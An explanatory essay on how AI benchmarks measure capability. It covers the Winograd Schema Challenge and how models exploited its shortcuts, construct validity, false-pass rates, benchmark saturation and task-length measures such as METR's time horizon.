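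In a 2015 study, people scored 92.1% on 143 of the schemas, so RoBERTa's 90.1% is close to human performance. *A Human-Machine Collaboration Framework for the Development of Schemas* (2024) disputes that machines have reached human level, arguing that they score up to 90% only on narrow subsets of schemas, while people score up to 100% on almost every type. The objection applies to some early results. One system scored 69% on a subset its developers had selected but no better than chance on another. RoBERTa, however, was tested on all 273 sentences, so the objection doesn't apply to its score.

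### How researchers found the shortcuts

A shortcut solution gets the right answers from features that happen to correlate with them in the test, without the ability the test is meant to measure. Researchers looked for shortcuts in four main ways.

In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues asked people to mark the sentences in WSC273 that word association alone could solve. They found 37, or 13.6%. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. Word association points to the roof because people write about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. These sentences broke the designers' rule, but they can't explain the high scores, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed at the other 236 would average about 57%.

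Trichelair's group also switched the two candidates wherever the sentence allowed it. For example, "Sue beat Sally because she had such a good start" becomes "Sally beat Sue because she had such a good start", and the answer should change from Sue to Sally. A program that understands who won will change its answer, whereas one that has linked the answer to a particular name or position will not. Language models scored lower after the switch, but the rule-based system in the first row of the table did not.

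Models may also have memorized the answers. Levesque and colleagues had warned that the test would work only if the answers were not already on the web, and the schemas had been online since the early 2010s. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites counts showing that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the WSC items, and that the Pile, another collection, contains around 30%. A 2020 study found that accuracy fell significantly when the overlap between test items and training text was small.

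The fourth approach changed the scoring. Under the usual rule, a program gets credit for each sentence separately. If it ignores the changed word and always answers "the trophy", it scores 50%. A stricter rule gives credit only when the program gets both sentences of a pair right, so this program scores zero and random guessing averages 25%. A program that scores 90% under the usual rule could score anywhere from 80% to 90% under the stricter one, depending on how many of its mistakes fall in the same pairs.

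In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues attributed much of the apparent progress to lax scoring, flaws in the sentences and leakage from training data. When they corrected for all three, existing models scored significantly lower. Kocijan and colleagues accept this analysis but point out that it covered fine-tuned systems, so it doesn't explain GPT-3's result.

### WinoGrande and adversarial filtering

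Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande to remove such shortcuts automatically. They paid crowd workers to write about 44,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences in pairs, gave each worker a random topic to prevent repetition, and told them to avoid word associations. Other workers checked that people could find the answers easily. The researchers then applied adversarial filtering, which uses machines to find and discard the items that machines solve too easily. Their algorithm, AfLite, works like this:

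1. RoBERTa converts each item into a long list of numbers that represents its wording and context.
2. The algorithm draws random samples of the items and trains a simple classifier on each sample to predict the right answer from the numbers. The classifiers are linear, which means that they only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results.
3. It counts how many of the classifiers get each item right.
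4. It discards the easiest items among those that more than 75% of the classifiers solved.
5. It repeats the process with the remaining items.

The idea is that a classifier this simple can't reason about the situation in a sentence, so if most of the classifiers find the answer, the wording must contain a clue. A typical discarded pair linked advanced rock climbing with being strong. The filter removed nearly three quarters of the collection, leaving 12,282 items.

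This method has two problems. The numbers come from RoBERTa, which may already have learned something true about climbers and strength, and the filter can't distinguish such knowledge from accidental cues, so it discards both. The filter also often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining items have no twin, so those items have lost the original protection against rules that ignore the changed word.

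Bad sentences also got through. Kocijan and colleagues found one in which a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths "because the tables/tablecloths were square", which gives away the answer because the tablecloths have already been described as square. Gevers and colleagues later rejected 82 of the 1,267 items in the validation set, which researchers commonly use because the test set's answers are private.

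At first the filtering seemed to work. The RoBERTa model that scored 90.1% on WSC273 scored only 79.1% on WinoGrande, where people scored 94%. But later systems narrowed the gap to about three points in less than two years. Others reached 84.6% and 89.4% in 2020, and UNICORN reached just over 91% in 2021. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 when given only a few examples.

### Rewording the sentences

A model that understands a sentence should also understand a paraphrase of it. Gevers and colleagues tested this by rewriting the WinoGrande validation set so that the blank came at the end of each sentence. They used five language models to generate paraphrases, then chose the best and corrected 433 of them by hand. They tested ten open models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT families, released between 2022 and 2024.

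Every model scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on the paraphrases. The best, Llama 2 70B, fell from 78% to 70%. On a sample of 100 items from the original challenge, the same model fell from 88% to 66%, and several others fell close to chance.

Memorization does not seem to explain the drop on WinoGrande. The Pile contains none of the validation items, yet models trained on it also did worse on the paraphrases. RedPajama, an open reproduction of the Llama 1 training data, contains 22 of the validation items. The Llama 1 models were probably trained on much the same text, but they did not do significantly better on those 22 items than on the rest.

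The drop may partly come from the scoring. For the original sentences, the researchers compared the probabilities of the words after the blank. In the paraphrases nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the candidates, which puts a long or unusual name at a disadvantage whatever the sentence is about. Gevers and colleagues consider the new measure better but acknowledge that it could explain the drop. Separating the effect of the rewording from that of the scoring would require rewording the sentences while keeping the scoring the same.

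Rewording may matter less than the *WinoWhat* result suggests. In *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much small changes to a prompt affect language models, paraphrases by other language models did comparatively little harm and sometimes improved the scores of open models. Typos and odd spacing did more damage, even to commercial frontier models. If the same is true of pronoun puzzles, the scoring probably caused much of the drop in *WinoWhat*.

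### Did the models have common sense?

Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, blame the choice of proxy task. The designers used pronoun resolution to test for common sense because they assumed a machine would need common sense to do it. They based this assumption on how people seem to solve the puzzles, such as by thinking about sizes and containers when reading the trophy sentence. Kocijan and colleagues now call the assumption a mistake, because a machine may do the same task by another method.

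They also criticise the test's coverage. Only one schema involves reasoning about what people know or believe about each other's beliefs, and hardly any involve crafts or farming. The pronoun always refers to something named in the text, but in ordinary English people also say things like "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", where "they" means staff who haven't been mentioned. Even a perfect score would therefore demonstrate only a small part of common sense.

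The opposite reading is that the models passed because they had picked up much of the relevant common sense from text. Word association accounts for too few of the sentences to explain their success. GPT-3 had no special training on the puzzles, and GPT-4 did well on WinoGrande even though studies found only about 1% of the benchmark's validation items online. Levesque and colleagues had allowed for this outcome in 2012, writing "so be it" if statistical methods that gathered common sense from large bodies of text worked better than formal reasoning. But they also said that a program using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything like reasoning, would not be following the spirit of the test.

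Part of the disagreement is about what counts as common sense. Knowing that people repair roofs and remove fallen trees is a small part of common sense, even if a program learns it from word counts. The designers excluded such cases as too shallow, but Kocijan and colleagues admit that the boundary between a word-matching rule and a piece of knowledge is often unclear. It is more useful to ask whether a model can use the same fact elsewhere. Someone who knows that a large trophy won't fit in a small suitcase can also pack a box, follow a story about moving house and explain the answer to the puzzle. When Kocijan and colleagues wrote their survey, models that solved the puzzles often could not even pick out the correct explanation from a list.

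That is good evidence against the models of 2019 to 2022 but little evidence about later ones, and the models in *WinoWhat* are also well behind the current frontier. The criticism of the test is better supported than the verdict on the models. High scores showed that the models had learned something about trophies and suitcases that worked for pronouns, but the challenge couldn't show whether it worked for anything else. Kocijan and colleagues claim more than their evidence supports when they write that WinoGrande was beaten "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". They rely mostly on general examples of AI errors, not on a measurement of common sense over the same years.

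In 2013, Charles Ortiz, who later helped to organise the contest, and others suggested that programs should have to explain their answers. The designers decided against it because they had no clear way to grade an explanation. Kocijan and colleagues now favour larger tasks, such as reading a long document and answering questions about it freely, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. With such tasks, judges would again disagree about the results, a problem the two-answer format had solved.

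## What passing a test shows about the ability behind it

Any milestone built on a proxy task, such as the Winograd Schema Challenge, rests on the assumption that a machine can't do the narrow task without the larger ability. Psychologists have had to defend similar assumptions about tests of people since the early twentieth century. In 1955, two psychologists described the kind of evidence that would justify treating a test score as a sign of something the test doesn't observe.

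### Four kinds of evidence

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses how to validate a test when no available measure can settle whether it works. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks only needs to check whether the scores predict good work, but a psychologist who wants to measure proneness to anxiety has nothing so definite to check against. Suppose that scores on a questionnaire correlate with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The questionnaire might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also match other students' ratings of tenseness, and have almost no relation to social class or career plans, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation, which strengthens the case for anxiety.

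Researchers now look for at least four kinds of evidence that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The simplest is that its questions fairly sample everything the ability covers. Some AI benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a good score on these questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

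Tests that measure the same thing should rank systems in much the same order, and when they do, their agreement is called convergent evidence. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept their makers claimed to measure, and compared the rankings. Benchmarks of reasoning mostly agreed with one another, as did benchmarks of knowledge, but benchmarks of social bias often didn't. Some pairs of bias benchmarks gave unrelated or even opposite rankings, so the bias benchmarks probably don't all measure the same thing.

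Discriminant evidence comes from tests of different constructs, which should rank systems differently. If a reasoning test and a knowledge test always rank models in the same order, a high score on the reasoning test doesn't show that a model is good at reasoning in particular. Desai and colleagues found something close to this. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark often matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks as well as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. Their method can detect differences between constructs, since it clearly separated benchmarks of refusing harmful requests from benchmarks of wrongly refusing harmless ones.

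They also found that BBQ, a popular benchmark of social bias, seems to have the wrong label. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced or may simply reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Benchmarks that scored answers in the same way, for instance by multiple choice, also tended to give similar rankings, and this effect was about twice as strong as the effect of sharing a concept.

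Poor discrimination doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, spelling and running speed are correlated because both improve with age, and newer models likewise tend to be better at most things. Desai and colleagues got similar results for models released before and after October 2024, which makes age alone a less likely explanation, but they didn't control for a model's overall strength.

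Predictive evidence shows that scores forecast something outside the test, ideally work that people care about for its own sake. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, offers partial evidence of this kind. Zhu took twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of software tools, and predicted models' scores on each of the four from their scores on the other eleven. With simple linear methods, which worked best, three summary scores per model gave slightly better predictions than one overall score. With methods based on decision trees, the single score did better. Zhu found no separate "economic" ability in the pattern of correlations, however, so a benchmark can do well on one check of validity and badly on another. Zhu also predicted only other benchmark scores, and whether those scores forecast performance in a real job is still unknown.

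### What a pass is worth

General capability is *sufficient* to pass a test if every general system would pass it. It is *necessary* if only a general system could. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on a computer is a test of the sufficient kind. A machine that can't manage it is probably not general, but a pocket calculator with a long enough display can do it too, so a pass tells us almost nothing. For a pass to be convincing, general capability has to be necessary. (When people say that passing the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence, they are claiming that intelligence is necessary for passing.)

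Real tests rarely have either property perfectly, so it helps to use probabilities. Call the chance that a non-general system passes the *false-pass rate*. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system which has passed is general:

P(general | pass) = P(pass | general) × P(general) / [P(pass | general) × P(general) + false-pass rate × P(not general)]

Suppose that before the test a system has a 10% chance of being general, and that a general system would pass 95% of the time. The table applies these figures to 1,000 such systems, 100 of which are general.

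| | False-pass rate of 50% | False-pass rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| General systems that pass | 95 | 95 |
| Non-general systems that pass | 450 | 18 |
| Chance that a system that passed is general | 95/545, or 17% | 95/113, or 84% |
| Chance that a system that failed is general | 5/455, or 1% | 5/887, or 1% |

The false-pass rate, which is how often systems without general ability pass, strongly affects what a pass shows but barely affects what a failure shows. A test that general systems nearly always pass can still be useless as a milestone if other systems pass it half the time.

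The starting figure of 10% is invented, and people will disagree about it. If the false-pass rate is 2%, someone who started at 1% should end at 32%, and someone who started at 50% should end at 98%. A sceptic and an enthusiast can therefore accept the same result, agree about how good the test is, and still reasonably reach different conclusions.

A milestone fails as evidence when its proposers underestimate the false-pass rate. If they believe the rate is 2% and it is really 50%, they will be 84% confident that a machine that passes has the ability, when they should be 17% confident. This error is easy to make because, before any machine has passed, the only known way to pass is the way humans do.

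A pass is also weaker evidence of general ability when many systems have attempted the test. If fifty independent teams each enter a non-general system with a 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If there is instead a 10% chance that one of the fifty systems is general, someone who hears only that "a machine has passed" should raise that 10% only to about 15%. Kocijan and colleagues recall that the computer scientist Craig Boutilier made the same point informally when Leora Morgenstern presented the Winograd challenge at a conference in 2012. He said that challenges often do get solved sooner or later, and asked whether success alone would convince the designers that a system was intelligent.

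### Chess and Go

Chess is the clearest case of an underestimated false-pass rate. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) names Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), among those who argued that winning at chess would require general intelligence. This was a reasonable guess at the time, because every strong chess player anyone had met could also hold a conversation, learn a new game and find the way home. The false-pass rate in that sample was zero, but the sample included only people.

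Deep Blue played by searching. A program of this kind lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on, producing a branching tree of positions. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches on things like material and king safety, then picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. Deep Blue could examine around 200 million positions a second, but neither the search nor the scoring helps with conversation or finding the way home.

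Some people then hoped that Go would be different. A Go player has around 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so the tree of possible moves grows too fast for the same kind of search. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the world's best players between 2015 and 2017, used neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning, which let it ignore most of the tree. AlphaGo couldn't play chess, and although its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Go required a more general method of building programs than Deep Blue's designers had used, but it didn't require a general program.

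Roitblat explains both results by the structure of the games. The rules of chess and Go fix the possible moves, both players can see the whole position, and nobody can dispute who has won. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, called problems with a clear goal and a definite set of moves well-structured. Many ordinary problems lack this structure. Someone who wants to reduce flooding in Venice has no fixed list of options and may never know whether the chosen one was best. It was wrong to expect machines to use the same general abilities on both kinds of problem, though the expectation was natural because people largely do.

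### Moving the goalposts

After Deep Blue's victory, chess came to matter less in discussions of intelligence. Many people in AI see a pattern here, the AI effect: once a machine can do something, people stop counting it as a sign of intelligence. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, from November 2025, Deni Ellis Béchard reports a friend's view that AI is already humanlike by the standards of 1995 and that the goalposts shift whenever it improves. Spelled out, the charge is this:

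1. Before machines could do some task, people said that the task required intelligence.
2. A machine now does it.
3. The same people deny that the machine is intelligent.
4. They have learned nothing in the meantime that bears on whether the task requires intelligence.
5. So they have changed the standard to avoid admitting that a machine has met it.

The first premise is often true of a field but not of its individual members. The people who now dismiss chess may never have thought it was a good test, and Hofstadter had predicted in 2011 that clever tricks would beat the Winograd challenge. Where the first premise does hold, the charge depends on the fourth, which was false for Deep Blue. Its win provided new evidence about chess by showing that a program that did nothing except search positions could beat the world champion. That evidence should raise an estimate of the false-pass rate.

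According to Scientific American, Hofstadter has argued that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" whenever machines reach an ability once thought uniquely human, in order to preserve humanity's distinction. That surely happens, but that motive doesn't make the change wrong, and other sciences often change their standards. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People first judged it by touch, and accepted thermometers partly because the readings agreed with what they felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and fitted into a theory of heat, so we now believe the thermometer when the two disagree.

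Someone who rejects a test after a machine has passed it should be able to name something that the test was supposed to guarantee and that the machine can't do. They should also be able to propose a new test that some possible machine could pass, and to state it before anyone knows how machines will do on it. A critic who can do both is correcting a bad proxy, while one who objects only because a machine passed, or who won't say what would count instead, is evading the result.

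Critics of Deep Blue had good reason to want a different test, since the machine could not play draughts or run a household. Critics of the Turing test also have good reason to propose a harder one when they point out that GPT-4o did no better at it than ELIZA. Other demands seem less justified. Béchard jokes that AI had not only to beat humans at chess and Go but also to solve PhD-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market, "because, of course, that's what it means to be human". Hardly anyone could do all of that, so these demands don't correct the original test if it was meant to show whether a machine is as capable as an ordinary person.

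### Benchmarks that claim to be general

Chess was a single task, and one obvious remedy is to test many tasks at once. Much of the current debate about construct validity in AI goes back to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), which attacks this idea. The title comes from a children's book in which the *Sesame Street* character Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The rooms are an odd assortment, including one with only carrots in it, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads back outside.

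Raji and colleagues compared the museum with two influential benchmarks. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by the objects they show, and GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, combines nine tasks with English text, including one based on Winograd schemas. Researchers treated high scores on both as steps towards flexible, general systems. But the makers had largely chosen tasks that were available and easy to score, and nobody had derived the tasks from a theory of what seeing or understanding language involves. A high average therefore showed only that a system was good at those particular tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind does not fix this failure of content evidence.

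They also argued that a benchmark can do harm by steering research. Their example was chess, where researchers put their effort into tree search, which won games but taught them little about intelligence. They recommended that benchmark makers stop claiming generality, describe each benchmark as a test of a specific task in a specific setting, and rely more on other methods, such as error analysis.

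Four years later, Bean and colleagues reviewed how common such problems were among benchmarks for language models. From 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, they selected 445 through a keyword search, screening by a language model, and review by 29 experts. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what the benchmark measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so nearly six in ten benchmarks had a disputed definition or none. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 35.2% of articles compared the benchmark with others of similar abilities, which is necessary for convergent evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether a lead was real or due to chance.

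The finding that about half of the articles offered some evidence of validity uses a loose standard, because it includes articles that merely argued that their design was closer to what users want. The counts are also approximate, since two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.524 where 1 is perfect agreement. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

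*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites these findings and concludes that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That conclusion is too strong, because missing evidence shows only that nobody has checked a benchmark or reported checking it. An unchecked benchmark may still be valid, but its results are a poor basis for settling a dispute.

### Could any test be enough?

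Roitblat goes further than any of these critics and claims that no set of benchmarks could demonstrate general intelligence. The argument has four steps:

1. A benchmark records whether a system gives correct answers.
2. A system can reach correct answers by a general method or by one that works only on that benchmark.
3. The answers don't reveal which method it used, so anyone who infers general intelligence from them commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. (If a general system would pass, it doesn't follow that whatever passes is general.)
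4. Benchmark questions have known answers, whereas general intelligence includes the ability to innovate in ways that nobody anticipated, so no collection of benchmarks covers it.

In Roitblat's analogy, you can't work out who took the cookies just from finding the jar empty. That is true, but crumbs on one child's shirt and good alibis for the others would be strong evidence. Inferring a cause from its effects is a fallacy in deductive logic, but scientists almost never deduce causes from effects. A pass on a test with a 2% false-pass rate doesn't prove that a system has the ability, but it should raise someone's confidence that it does from 10% to 84%. The fourth step depends on Roitblat's definition of a benchmark as a collection of problems with their correct responses, so it doesn't apply to a test like Ng's, in which a judge sets open-ended work.

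The usual reply, which underlies the Turing test, is that we judge other people by their performance too, so the same evidence should count for a machine. Cronbach and Meehl likewise described psychological constructs as "evidenced by performance but distinct from it".

The same exam result can be strong evidence of ability in a person but weak evidence in a machine. Roitblat points out that psychologists who give a person an intelligence test already assume that the person has human intelligence and want to know how much, whereas with a machine the question is whether it has intelligence at all. A large vocabulary is a useful sign in people because it tends to go with other abilities, but a machine's designers determine its vocabulary. Practice also makes the results hard to compare. Roitblat cites a figure from the College Board, which runs the SAT, that 20 hours of practice is associated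 with a gain of 115 points, and language models have had access to far more practice material than any student could memorise in that time.

This answer shows that the false-pass rate for machines has to come from studying machines. It doesn't show that the rate is always high or that nobody could estimate it. Roitblat also claims that training destroys the correlations that make such tests informative about people, but later evidence counts against this. In data Zhu collected in July 2026, every pair of the twelve benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Part of this is because newer models are generally better, and correlations among benchmarks give no information about abilities that no benchmark covers. But a high score on one test clearly carries some information about performance on others.

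Roitblat's position is less sweeping than the claim about benchmarks suggests, because the paper calls for carefully designed experiments to test whether a competence is general, like the ones psychologists used in the 1980s to find out whether animals had learned concepts or only specific associations. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes something similar using Cronbach and Meehl's idea of a nomological network, a set of stated relations between a construct, other constructs and observable things. For instance, a theory of reasoning might predict that a model which reasons well will also cope with reworded problems and spot errors in other people's arguments. Researchers can test those predictions without deciding whether "reasoning" exists as a separate thing inside the model.

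The more such predictions a model met, including some that test-specific tricks would probably fail, the harder it would be to explain its success without concluding that it has the ability. So the strong claim is right about any single fixed benchmark, and right that no set of results is proof, but it is wrong if it means that performance can never give good reason to believe a machine is general.

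## Saturation: when a test stops telling systems apart

Even a test that measures the right ability can become saturated, meaning that the leading systems score too close to the maximum for the test to show which is better. A saturated test can still show that a new system meets a certain standard.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation. In both cases the top models score too close together to tell apart, but on a stagnant benchmark their scores are well below the maximum, so a new kind of model may still pull ahead. For example, results on the PROTEINS benchmark stalled and then suddenly jumped (*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, 2022). Saturation also differs from reaching human level, since two models can both outscore people and still differ clearly from each other.

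### Three causes of saturation

Scores can bunch at the top because the systems have mastered the task. If every model multiplies ten-digit numbers without error, including numbers it has never seen, a multiplication test can no longer distinguish them. Akhtar and colleagues point out that this kind of saturation is progress.

Errors in the answer key can also limit scores. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model that scores higher must be reproducing some of the official mistakes, which suggests that it has seen them. Faulty grading software has the same effect. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, used to stop programs written for the scientific programming benchmark SciCode after 60 seconds, so it marked some slow but correct programs as failures. In September 2026 it raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded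 the results.

Finally, a test may contain too narrow a range of difficulty. An arithmetic exam for ten-year-olds can't show which of two mathematics professors is better, even if one is far better.

Experts can help separate these causes by reviewing the questions that top models still get wrong. If the experts agree with the models, the answer key is wrong. If the models are wrong, they have not mastered the task. When hardly any wrong answers are left, only harder questions on the same subject can show whether the models are equally good.

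### How easy questions hide a difference in ability

Psychologists developed item response theory to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of a test, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains. In a common version of the theory, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The chance of success is 50% when the two are equal. The question's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

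The table compares two models, with abilities of 3 and 5, on three tests whose questions all have a = 1. The last column gives roughly how many questions each test would need for the expected gap to exceed the usual 95% margin for chance.

| Difficulty of the questions | Model with ability 3 | Model with ability 5 | Gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 95% | 99% | 4 points | 120 |
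| b = 4 | 27% | 73% | 46 points | 7 |
| b = 8 | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 120 |

The same two models appear in every row. Their scores are almost equal on the easy test, which needs about seventeen times as many questions as the middle one to tell them apart. The hardest test is no better than the easy one, because both models get nearly everything wrong.

Questions with higher discrimination separate models better only when the models' ability is close to the questions' difficulty. With a = 2, the models would score 12% and 88% on the middle test, which separates them more clearly. On the easy test, they would score 99.8% and over 99.9%, so it would saturate sooner.

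Saturation can also look like a slowdown in AI. Suppose the best model's ability rises by one unit a year, from 0 to 5. Its score on the easy test goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 1 even though ability grows at a constant rate. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that slower gains near the maximum of real benchmarks don't prove that AI progress is stalling, and that a score of 100% need not mean total mastery.

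### How long hard tests last

Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, an estimate of how much the gap would vary by chance. If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. They found high saturation, an index of at least 0.7, in 29 of the 60.

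Many benchmarks reach that level early. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had reached it, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. The trend with age alone was not statistically significant, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the properties together. However, the index's formula includes the number of questions, so larger tests would tend to get lower values anyway.

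The total of 29 is less reliable than the study's evidence about which benchmarks saturate. The index takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it also counts benchmarks as saturated when the top models are stuck at a low score. It also uses the square root of the number of questions, to stop very large tests from dominating the results. Suppose the first and fifth models score 90% and 88% on 10,000 questions. The gap is about four and a half times the standard error, so the test clearly separates them, but the index treats the test as if it had 100 questions and gives it a score of 0.82, which counts as high saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category.

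They also found that private test sets made no difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. They found no meaningful difference between benchmarks with fixed-choice and open-ended answers, in groups of 28 and 31. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

Scores can rise quickly even on tests designed to be extremely hard. In January 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialist questions from many subjects. They had kept only questions that leading models of the time failed, and the best models scored below 10%. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test in its rankings with HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. Because the two tests use different sets of questions, the scores don't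 measure exactly how much models improved.

The top scores on HLE-Diamond are still below 100%, but only half of the test separates the two leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions. Claude scored 58% on the knowledge questions and Astra scored 50%, which accounts for all of Claude's overall lead of 68% to 64%.

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score on its 50 problems was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 Tier 4 problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the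 last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated fourteen months after its release.

The correction explains little of the rise. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* page, the model ranked fifth among those Epoch tracked when OpenAI released it in August 2025, yet it scores 12% on the corrected problems, while the best score on record is 100%. But without the correction, scores might have levelled off well below 100%, and people could have mistaken the effect of errors in the test for the limit of AI's mathematical ability.

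### Harder questions and new versions

Harder questions and new versions of a test postpone saturation. Switching to unsolved problems, task length or text prediction changes what the test measures. Linking scores across many tests keeps old and new models comparable, but only while someone continues to supply harder tests.

In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) consider a benchmark useless from the start if the top model already scores 80%. They recommend that the top model start between 0.1% and 10%, and cite a suggestion by Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. Such a test can't rank current models, for the reason shown in the table's bottom row. Starting in the recommended range doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will stay useful for long, as shown by FrontierMath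 Tier 4, which started at about 5%.

Another way to make a test harder is to delete the questions that models can already answer. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it also solved the other 30 every time, it would score 84% on the full test. Deleting questions therefore lowers the score without making any question harder. It also widens the percentage gap between two leading models, even though they still differ on the same number of questions. As with WinoGrande's filter, what the test covers depends on which questions current models fail.

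Replacing whole benchmarks avoids some of these problems, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks in its Intelligence Index, and it added or updated every one of them in 2026. The Decoder reported a top score of 50 on the version launched in January 2026, down from 73 on the previous version. A change of version can also raise a score. At its maximum effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 in September and 57 on version 5 in October.

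Retesting old models would restore the comparison, but it costs money, and companies withdraw models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress since 2023, stopped using the Intelligence Index in November 2026 because Artificial Analysis had tested only the newest models on version 5.

### Problems that nobody has solved

A test maker can avoid both easy questions and wrong answer keys by using problems that nobody has solved. FrontierMath Erdős, for example, consists of unsolved research problems. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the company has also evaluated its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year.

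Unsolved problems have no answer key, so someone has to read each solution or have it written in a form that a computer can verify. The difficulty of the problems is also unknown. Generations of experts have failed to solve some of them, while others remain open because few people have tried. Each problem can test discovery only once, since later models can learn the published solution.

Such a benchmark measures whether a system can make discoveries, a different ability from answering exam questions. Success can be impressive, but failure shows little about general capability, because most competent people have never solved an open research problem either. Judges may also disagree about what counts as new. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, described a dispute in late 2026 over whether an OpenAI paper contained new mathematical theory. The dispute depended on what earlier work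 the paper should have cited.

### Task length as a scale

METR, a research group in Berkeley, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, mainly in software engineering. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. It estimates the time for tasks that nobody has completed under these conditions.
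2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same form as item response theory, with human time in place of difficulty:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can reliably complete one-hour tasks.

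*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Gains this large would soon reach the ceiling of a test scored from 0 to 100%, but a scale measured in hours has no maximum.

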